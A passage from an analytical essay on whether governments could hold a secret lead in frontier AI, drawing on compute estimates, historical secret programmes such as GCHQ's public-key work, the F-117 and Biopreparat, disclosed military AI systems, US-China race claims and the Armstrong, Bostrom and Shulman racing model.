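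An agency with useful private data may not need to train a model, since it can include the data in a commercial model's input. For cyber operations, it could combine an ordinary model with its own records of software flaws and a copy of the network it wanted to test. The combination might beat every public tool at that one task.

An unreleased company model is cheaper still, because the company has already paid to train it. In August 2026 a top National Security Agency official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Like the forecasting clause in the Pentagon's contracts, this is weak evidence against a secret lead.

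### The case against a hidden lead

Those who think a secret lead is improbable point out that companies have the people, the chips and the customers who pay for both. A state that started its own project would have to outspend them on research or hire away their staff, and it couldn't recover any of the cost by selling the result. The scale of the sites and OpenAI's $9 billion for research computing support this argument. The Pentagon's reliance on commercial models also supports it, but more weakly.

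The argument is strongest against a state that tries to win by using more compute. It also depends on companies holding most of the relevant resources, which is truer of researchers than of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Much of the rest went to things like advertising, cloud customers and other companies' models, so a secret run wouldn't have to take chips from a frontier laboratory.

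### What could make a hidden lead possible

A better training method could reduce the compute a state needs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was more capable, so the size of the final run is an imperfect guide to ability. If a secret team found a method ten times as efficient as the companies', it could match a run of 5×10^27 FLOP with about 146,000 H100-equivalents. That would still require a large site, but several known data centres could spare that many chips.

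Outsiders would have almost no way to detect a government's secret discovery of a better AI method. They can only judge how likely it is. Companies have more researchers and far more computing for experiments than governments do, which makes a secret government lead less likely. Companies also copy each other quickly. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. This is good evidence that a public lead in methods doesn't last, but weaker evidence about a secret one, because rivals would have no product to study.

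A state could also steal a model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that China has penetrated the leading American laboratories, but parts of the published text are redacted, so readers can't check all the evidence. If spies copied the weights of an unreleased model, their government could have a better model than the public has without training one. But that model would be no better than the company's own, and the government would have to keep stealing or start training models itself to keep up.

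Copying a model's answers is easier than stealing its weights. In a method called distillation, a developer collects many replies from someone else's model and trains its own model on them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such copying, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. A developer can copy some answers and still do a great deal of original work, so the institute's conclusion that Chinese developers can't train the best models independently seems too strong. Distillation helps a weaker developer catch up, but it is a poor way to overtake the model it copies.

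Seizure would be harder to hide. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic became public within days. A government that took over a whole company would also have to keep its staff, customers and investors quiet. Proposals for a national project usually assume that the public would know about it.

State-owned computing is a more practical route. El Capitan, a supercomputer for nuclear weapons research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 chips, each with nearly the same maximum speed as an H100. At 40% utilization, it would need about eleven months to do the Grok 4 training run, and its nuclear work would have to stop. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If its chips match the B200's speed, it could do the same run in about nine weeks. Machines like this make a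 secret model of 2025 quality quite feasible for the United States, but they fall well short of what a lead in late 2026 would probably require.

### The United States and China

The US government can buy advanced chips from American companies, so it could assemble the hardware for a secret model more easily than China could. It would have more trouble keeping the project quiet, because it would need staff from a small group of companies whose employees know each other, suppliers that report their sales to investors, and at least a few members of Congress.

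China's main problem is chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Each H100-equivalent there costs about $79,000 and uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as one at Colossus 2. The site would take six months to do the Grok 4 training run and about five years to do one ten times as large. These times assume 40% utilization, which may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as an open question.

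A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may keep this gap open. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China's whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. American export policy could narrow the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

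Electricity is less of a problem for China, whose grid carries about twice the average load of the US grid. The Chinese government also has more control over companies and the press, so it could probably hide a site's purpose more easily. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to identify their customers. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese AI data centres and their links to the military. Investigators can use these links to decide where to look first, but a company that sells to the army may use most of its computers for civilian work, such as running shopping apps.

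China also has state-backed institutes that openly aim for artificial general intelligence. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) names two, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Their work shows that the Chinese state wants such a system and pays for research on it outside the commercial laboratories. But to train a secret frontier model, the state would probably have to take scarce chips from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outsiders might notice weaker or delayed releases from those companies before finding the secret site.

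## Comparing with earlier secret programmes

Governments have kept large technical projects secret before, some for decades. Their history gives a rough idea of how far ahead such projects get and what eventually exposes them, though it can't show whether a secret AI model exists. A programme's lead is the time between its first success and the first public equivalent, but the programme can stay hidden for much longer. Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, was about six years ahead with one idea in cryptography and kept it secret for almost 28 years.

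### Two discoveries in cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. Public-key cryptography removes this need, because anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical version that became widely used.

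GCHQ had got there earlier. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, traces his idea to a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone system in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it. An eavesdropper heard only the noise. Ellis realised that two people might not need a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, and in November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way to do it:

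1. The recipient picks two large prime numbers and sends only their product.
2. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power of that product, divides the result by the product, and sends back the remainder.
3. The recipient uses the two primes to reverse the calculation.

With the primes 5 and 7, for example, the recipient sends 35. If the message is 2, the sender works out 2^35, divides it by 35 and sends back the remainder, 18. The recipient raises 18 to the fifth power and divides by 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. The recipient needs both primes to find the right power. Splitting 35 into 5 and 7 is easy, but nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to split a product hundreds of digits long.

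Cocks was a little over three years ahead of RSA. A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, invented what the public knows as Diffie-Hellman key exchange, but he wrote it up only in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's best-known paper. Any claim that he had a longer lead relies on people's memories.

GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that experts accept the claim. According to a discussion on Cryptography Stack Exchange, a specialist forum, a document obtained from the NSA also supports the dates. But that document is from December 1977, after the public papers had appeared, so it is weaker evidence than one from 1973 would be.

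Schneier also argues that GCHQ never understood what it had found, because armed forces can pass keys down the chain of command and rarely need to talk securely to strangers. This is a little unfair to Ellis, who says he started from the trouble of managing huge quantities of keys. Still, the discovery gave governments very little for years, which shows that a secret lead in theory can exist for a long time without producing a new capability. According to Schneier, the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III, was not built until the 1980s.

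The NSA helped to keep a second discovery secret, a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, but this time a company also knew about it. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages from cash machines, and the project led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the designers had known about the attack by 1974.

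In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets many pairs of messages encrypted with the same key, each pair differing in a chosen way. The key cancels out when the attacker compares the two inputs to one of the cipher's lookup tables. Some differences then come out of the table more often than others, and with enough pairs, these patterns reveal the key. IBM chose the DES tables so that the attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, the IBM team kept its reasons for choosing them secret because they would have given away the attack.

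IBM had known of the method for about 16 years when academic researchers published it in 1990. Coppersmith helped to design DES and had a motive to defend it, but outsiders can check his account against the tables, which have been public since the 1970s. They resist the attack unusually well, even though nobody had published it when the tables were released.

Outsiders had noticed the secrecy around DES, and many suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it. The designers were hiding something, but it was a strength of the cipher. People speculating about classified AI can easily make the same mistake.

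### The F-117, the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat

The US Air Force decided to build the F-117, an attack aircraft that is very hard to see on radar, in December 1978. It entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon first acknowledged it in November 1988. By then it had been secret for ten years and in use for five. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) puts the programme's cost at $6.56 billion for 59 aircraft. About 3,500 people worked at the base in Nevada. Those who lived near Las Vegas flew to the base every week without telling their families where they were going.

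Outsiders knew about stealth research but had little idea what the aircraft looked like. In 1986 a toy company sold a model kit of an imaginary "F-19" with smooth curves, but the real aircraft is all flat panels. The mathematics behind those panels was partly public, because Lockheed's engineers used work that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in 1962. According to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, the magazine printed a photograph of the aircraft's full outline five months after the Pentagon's announcement.

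Secrecy made the F-117 less useful. Pilots could train only at night until the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft, and in 1990 the unit was still joining exercises to fit it into wider war plans. A secret AI model would have a similar problem, because people can't plan to use a tool they don't know about.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began in 1942 and became public on 6 August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Nuclear Museum's *Secrecy Unveiled* gives its cost as $2 billion, and History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* says about 130,000 people worked on it. Its security was much worse than people suggest when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as proof that a state can hide almost anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes an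 official history's count of over 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage. Several Protestant ministers in the South preached about uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet. According to Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, politicians and journalists in Washington treated the project as an open secret shortly before the bomb was used.

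In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked for recent articles on nuclear fission and found that scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on it for two years. Without any leaked information, he concluded that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly started a Soviet programme, but Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether he ever saw the letter. Soviet spies had also been sending reports on the British work since 1941, so Flerov's letter probably deserves less credit than it usually gets.

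Flerov was right about the Allies and mostly wrong about Germany, which never had a large bomb project. He could tell from the missing papers that scientists considered the subject sensitive, but not how far anyone had got. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold results voluntarily. Szilard withheld his own in February 1940, well before there were any bomb factories to hide. AI companies now withhold methods for ordinary commercial reasons, so missing papers would be an even poorer clue today.

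One of the papers the physicists withheld showed that graphite is very good at slowing neutrons, which helps to keep a nuclear chain reaction going. German scientists measured its properties wrongly, decided it was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which they couldn't get enough of. Even so, the American lead was short. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

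The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, dates the decision to expand it to 1971–72, just as the Soviet Union was agreeing to a treaty that banned such weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug research and production organisation. Each secret activity had a cover story, or "legend", so if an outsider heard about work on a dangerous virus, officials could say the laboratory was developing a vaccine. Most of the staff didn't know about the wider programme.

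Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and the organisation's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 (both dates from CISSM, 2013). According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The public didn't learn his name until a British newspaper told his story in 1994. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up after his defection.

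A much earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible for years.

The Soviet Union led in making biological weapons, partly because the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, but it was not ahead in biology generally. It depended on genetic methods that Western scientists had published, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, one of its small bombs closely resembled a declassified American design.

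### Three threats that outsiders overestimated

Many Allied scientists feared that Germany was up to two years ahead in building an atomic bomb. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, and Werner Heisenberg was among the world's best physicists. The Nuclear Museum explains that American officials, without evidence to the contrary, assumed Germany's best scientists had the full capacity of its industry behind them. By the end of 1942, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. The Allies' secrecy made this harder to discover, because military intelligence officers weren't allowed to know enough about atomic energy to recognise useful evidence.

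A mission called Alsos followed the advancing armies to find out. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from documents in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb and was far behind in reactor research (U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Assuming the worst may have been a sensible reason to start work in 1942, but it was a badly wrong estimate of what Germany was doing, because it equated having talent and factories with having a project.

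American fears of a "missile gap" had a similar origin. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US analysts estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The estimate was largely about what Soviet factories could produce, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting that they were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force wanted more missiles of its own and gave some of the highest estimates. Satellites then began to photograph the places where the Soviet missiles would have to be. In September 1961, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians usually put the number of missiles actually ready at about four.

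Anyone who treats a count of a country's chips as evidence of a finished AI model makes the same error.

In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Analysts had concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for rockets. Specialists in the State and Energy departments had disputed that conclusion, though most readers of the estimate's summary would not have noticed how serious the disagreement was. Much of the claim about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom US intelligence officers had not questioned themselves before the war.

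Analysts also had a seemingly respectable reason for the mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than US intelligence had believed. Analysts didn't want to underestimate Iraq again, and it had a real history of deception. By 2002 they were treating the absence of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Once analysts reason this way, almost nothing can change their minds. People make the same mistake when they explain every clumsy government chatbot as cover for a better one.

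### Military AI that came to light

Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to use image recognition on drone video. Analysts couldn't watch all the footage, so software would mark objects such as vehicles and people. By the end of the year, US forces were using an early version against Islamic State. The Department of Defense announced the project, but Google's part in it became news only when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018, about six months after the company's contract began.

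Google said its software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. Thousands of its employees objected that the same images could help the military kill people, and in June 2018 the company said it wouldn't renew the contract. Other suppliers, including Palantir, continued the work. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's role as a supplier had been secret for only a few months, and the technology itself was fairly ordinary.

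Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Jerusalem Post named it in May 2021, in an account of that month's war in Gaza. In November 2023, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it much more critically, reporting that it was helping the army produce targets far faster than people could. The military presents this speed as an advantage and says analysts check the recommendations.

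In April 2024 the same outlets described Lavender, which rates people. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name, and that roughly 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The military denies using AI to identify terrorists and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

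The denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture from February 2023, in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning during the 2021 war to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones. The lecture makes it more likely that a system of this kind existed, but it doesn't confirm the number of people on the list or the 20-second checks. Neither Lavender nor Gospel appears to need methods more advanced than those publicly known. Outsiders lacked information about the data, the error rate and how much the army relied on the results.

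Unit 8200 has also built a language model. In March 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that the unit was training the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. The work had accelerated after the war began in October 2023, so disclosure took about 17 months. A former officer had hinted at the project, however, in a public talk in 2024. The military declined to discuss its tools in detail, and nobody has publicly established how well the model works or how widely the army uses it.

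This case most resembles a separate government model, because the state did the training itself. But Meta trained Llama 3, a public model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, so 100 billion words would be only one or two percent as much text. The state's model could easily be better than any public one at following a phone call in Palestinian dialect and still be far behind in general ability.

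The Israeli military also used commercial models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after October 2023. Microsoft later said it had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, which makes its finding much less reassuring.

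The reported use of Claude in the US raid on Caracas became public the following month, though neither Anthropic nor the Department of Defense confirmed it. Press reports linked Claude to the early 2026 US strikes on Iran within days of the first attacks. The Decoder reported that commercial models analysed targets there, but didn't name the models. Reports from unnamed officials are better evidence that Claude was available to the military than of what it contributed.

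### What made a lead possible

| Programme | Start | Public equivalent | Disclosure | Route of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Soviet test in 1949 | August 1945 | Use in war |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 | 1976–77 | December 1997 | Official release |
| Soviet biological weapons expansion, including Biopreparat | 1971–72 | None known | 1989 to Britain, early 1990s to the public | Defectors |
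| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | By 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | Paper by one of the designers |
| F-117 | 1978 | None before disclosure | November 1988 | Official announcement |
| Google's work on Maven | 2017 | Commercial image recognition, already available | March 2018 | Press report |
| Gospel | By May 2021 | Similar methods already public | May 2021, with more detail in November 2023 | Press, then anonymous insiders |
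| Lavender | By late 2023 | Similar methods already public | April 2024 | Anonymous officers |
| Unit 8200's language model | About 2023 | Stronger general models already on sale | March 2025 | A public talk, then anonymous insiders |
| Claude in Venezuela | January 2026 | Claude models already on sale | February 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Claude in Iran | Early 2026 | Claude models already on sale | Within days | Unnamed sources |

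States usually got a real lead where they controlled the scarce experts or materials and the result had no commercial market. Nobody could buy enriched uranium in 1945, and the US government employed many of the physicists who knew how to use it. Mark and Scher point out that the basic science had been public for years. The government added the infrastructure to turn it into a weapon. The Air Force was the only customer for the F-117, and the treaty ban left no legal market for what Biopreparat made.

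Cryptography fits this pattern less well. GCHQ's lead in public-key methods ended within a few years once a handful of academics took up the problem. But differential cryptanalysis stayed secret until 1990, even though IBM, which knew of it, was a private company with a banking customer. IBM had agreed to keep the secret, and few people outside government were doing serious research on ciphers in the 1970s. A commercial market therefore ends a lead mainly by paying many people in competing organisations to work on the same problem.

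For general-purpose AI, governments meet neither condition. Most of the people who can train a frontier model work for companies, which also own most of the chips, and the market is enormous. Mark and Scher suggest that chips may be "the fissile material of the future". Like fissile material, chips are scarce and can be put under government controls, but their ownership is different. In 1945 the US government had the only large supply of bomb material, whereas in 2026 it has to buy its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

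The conditions do hold for some narrower kinds of AI. Only a state has years of intercepted phone calls like those used to train Unit 8200's model, and no ordinary company needs software to tell one air-defence radar from another.

IBM's silence suggests that a company could also discover a better training method and agree with a government to keep it secret. Today the company would have to stop rivals from finding the same method and employees from taking it to new jobs. IBM had far fewer rivals to worry about. But a lead of months would matter in AI, so the secret wouldn't have to last nearly as long as IBM's.

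Five successful cases are also a weak basis for a general rule. The Soviet government controlled its country's computer scientists and had no commercial market to compete with, yet it fell so far behind that it copied IBM's machines. State control may make a secret lead possible, but it doesn't produce good ideas or competent organisations.

### Secrets that never came out

The table can't include programmes that are still secret, and part of the Soviet one still is. Nearly everything outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from scientists in its supposedly civilian part. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that the larger, military part remained unknown. Russia has made it a crime to reveal details, and its official position is now that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

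The AI cases seem to have come out much faster than the older ones, most of them within about a year and a half. Some of this difference must be an illusion, because the only recent secrets known so far are those that came out quickly. Suppose ten secret AI projects began in 2023, two leaked within two years, and the other eight will stay hidden until 2040. An analyst in December 2026 would know about only two of them and might conclude that AI secrets last less than two years.

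Some kinds of project are also more likely to leak than others. Google's employees could read about Maven on internal message boards, and officers who used Lavender had moral objections to it. A small team that improved a model for finding software flaws would have fewer people who could leak, and they would probably have less reason to. Reporters may have learned of combat uses more because those uses trouble people than because they are the most common.

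Official disclosure introduces a different bias because it tends to leave out discoveries that still give an agency an advantage. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal a cryptographic secret only once secrecy clearly has no further benefit. By the time GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography, the public had been using the same mathematics for two decades. The NSA has sometimes claimed to have invented the technique before hearing of the British work, but Schneier noted in 1998 that outsiders still didn't know whether this was true.

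The best-known secret programmes also tend to be successes, such as the F-117, which is now in museums. This makes secret work look more impressive than it usually is. Few people remember the US Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, which was a special access programme for much of its life. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on it by the time it cancelled the programme in January 1991, and the aircraft never flew.

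## Testing the claim that states are in an AI race

American officials often defend spending on AI, and secrecy about it, by saying their country is in a race with China. Some mean only that the two states compete in AI, as they do in cars or batteries. Others mean that each is hurrying to gain a military advantage before the other. A few mean that both are trying to be first to build human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

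Export controls, subsidies and official plans are enough to show that states are competing. In a military race, each side would also speed up because of what it believed the other was doing, and would accept costs or dangers it would otherwise refuse. A race to AGI between states would also require at least one government to commit chips, money and people on a scale that makes sense only if being first matters a great deal.

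### Competition and military advantage

There is little dispute that the United States and China are competing in AI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and made global technological dominance the aim. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before he met Xi there, the US Department of Commerce restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

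Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If he is right, neither government has much reason to slow down.

The evidence for a military race is mixed. In a strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth told the Department of Defense to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which is close to a definition of racing. The department had also cut back its testing of major weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's PLA wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. But Congress was in no hurry to fund the AI Arsenal and had provided nothing for it by December 2026, and most of the PLA's published requests were for small prototypes.

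Each armed force is buying AI with the other in mind. It is much harder to show that either buys faster when the other does, because each would want software for sorting images and planning supplies even if the other didn't exist.

### A race to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the passage as a sign that Washington may want more control over AI development. But the commission can only advise, and while its recommendation shows what some people wanted the United States to do, it isn't evidence of what China was doing. Nothing public suggests that Congress created the programme.

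The White House's AI Action Plan, published eight months later, didn't take up the idea of a state project to build AGI. It promised faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation and wider use of AI in the armed forces. It also asked agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, so officials probably weren't satisfied with what they knew about China.

Chinese plans emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI first. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets 2027 and 2030 targets for how widely the economy should use AI devices and agents. The state's guidance funds also go mostly to civilian industry. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years could still set such targets, but it would be odd for it to concentrate on them.

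China's chip purchases are a more telling clue. The United States allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* covers an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders". He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chips instead and were probably many years behind. A state that thought the race would be over in two years would want every good chip it could legally buy. Developing its own chips makes more sense for a long competition. But Chinese officials may also distrust American hardware or expect Washington to cut off the supply again, so the small orders don't prove that Beijing is unworried about AGI.

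Not all Chinese experts regard very advanced AI as an American fantasy. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published essays calling for more caution in developing AI. Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the idea of slowing down, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber (*Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to help improve its own successors. Neither remark shows that a state project exists. Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which someone concerned only with winning would not propose.

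So companies in both countries say they want AGI, and both governments help them, but there is little evidence that either state has organised a race to it.

### The sceptics and their critics

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the public record doesn't show a Chinese government effort to reach AGI first. He worries that American talk of a race could prompt such an effort. If Chinese leaders keep hearing that Washington intends to use AGI to dominate them, they have a new reason to want it themselves.

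Other sceptics object to the metaphor of a race, which implies a finish line and one winner. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that in earlier industrial revolutions, countries gained power mainly by spreading a new technology through their whole economy, and less by inventing it first. If AI is similar, a lead of a few months in the best model is worth very little. Sceptics also point out that AI companies use talk of a race to argue against regulation, and armed forces use it to ask for money.

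Those who believe in the race reply that the records of a secret Chinese project would be secret too, and that Beijing could redirect its companies quickly if it changed its mind. These points can explain why nobody has found evidence of a race, but they aren't evidence of one. Their better reply, to Ding, is that a short lead could matter a lot in some fields even if most of the economy takes decades to adapt. A state that had the best model for finding software flaws three months before its rival could break into a great many networks in that time. As for motives, people with an interest in the claim can still be right, and some of those who play the race down have interests too.

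Much of this disagreement is about whether any developer can gain a lasting lead. If AI systems could soon do most of the work of improving AI, the first developer to reach that point might pull further ahead every month. If rivals keep catching up within months, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, nobody wins the race. The question is still open, but a government may start racing without settling it, simply because it fears that its rival believes a lasting lead is possible.

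### How ignorance of a rival changes behaviour

A government that can't see what its rival has often plans for something worse than it thinks likely, as American officials did during the missile gap. This was understandable, because wasting money on an unnecessary programme is better than risking defeat in a war for lack of a necessary one.

Suppose US officials put the chance of a secret Chinese AGI project at 10%. They might start their own project as insurance. Chinese intelligence would notice some of the hiring and building, and Beijing might then start a project for the same reason. US officials would discover it and conclude that they had been right. Each government could act reasonably at every step, and the two would still end up in a race neither wanted.

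Ignorance can also reduce the pressure to cut corners, as when a leading state doesn't know that a rival is only a week behind. States can exploit ignorance by hiding a lead to avoid alarming others or by claiming a lead they don't have. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger, so researchers have built formal models of the problem.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

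A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with enmity of 0.5, two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.2. The trailing team can win only by setting its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's.

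- If the leader chooses safety of 0.5, the trailing team can win with just under 0.3. Winning is then worth about 0.3 to it, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it cuts its safety and overtakes.
- If the leader chooses 0.4, the trailing team would need just under 0.2. Winning would be worth about 0.2, and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by cutting.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In symbols, if s is the leader's safety, Δ its lead and e the enmity, the trailing team stops competing when s − Δ = s(1 − e). This gives s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues use. If the lead stayed the same but enmity rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could choose total safety and the trailing team still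 wouldn't compete.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others in which the teams know less. Write n for the number of teams and μ for the highest possible capability. All three safety levels stop at 1:

- No information: teams don't know even their own capability, and all choose safety of μ/(en).
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses x/(en − e + 1).
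- Public information: everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader chooses Δ/e.

A higher μ means that ability counts for more and that skimping on safety helps less. Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Highest capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
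| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Surprisingly, the race is always safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. In the first row, a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting its safety a little would change who wins. Cutting further would definitely add danger but only slightly improve its chance of winning, so it stops at 0.5. Once the teams know their capabilities, the one behind knows exactly how much it has to cut to win, and the leader has to cut first to stay ahead. If they learn that they are exactly level, both have to give up safety entirely.

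In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues say that danger grows as teams learn more about each other and about themselves. Their formulas don't quite support this. In the second row, making private information public lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%, and they acknowledge later in the paper that this can happen when enmity and μ are low. With private information, a weak team takes big risks because it fears its rival is stronger, even when the rival is also weak. Public information would reduce that fear.

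For governments, the comparison between private and public information is probably more useful, because a state knows a good deal about its own laboratories and much less about its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard it is to build such an AI, so teams effectively don't know their own capability either. That was a fair description in 2013, but it is less convincing for developers who can now test each new model against the last.

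### Adding luck to the race

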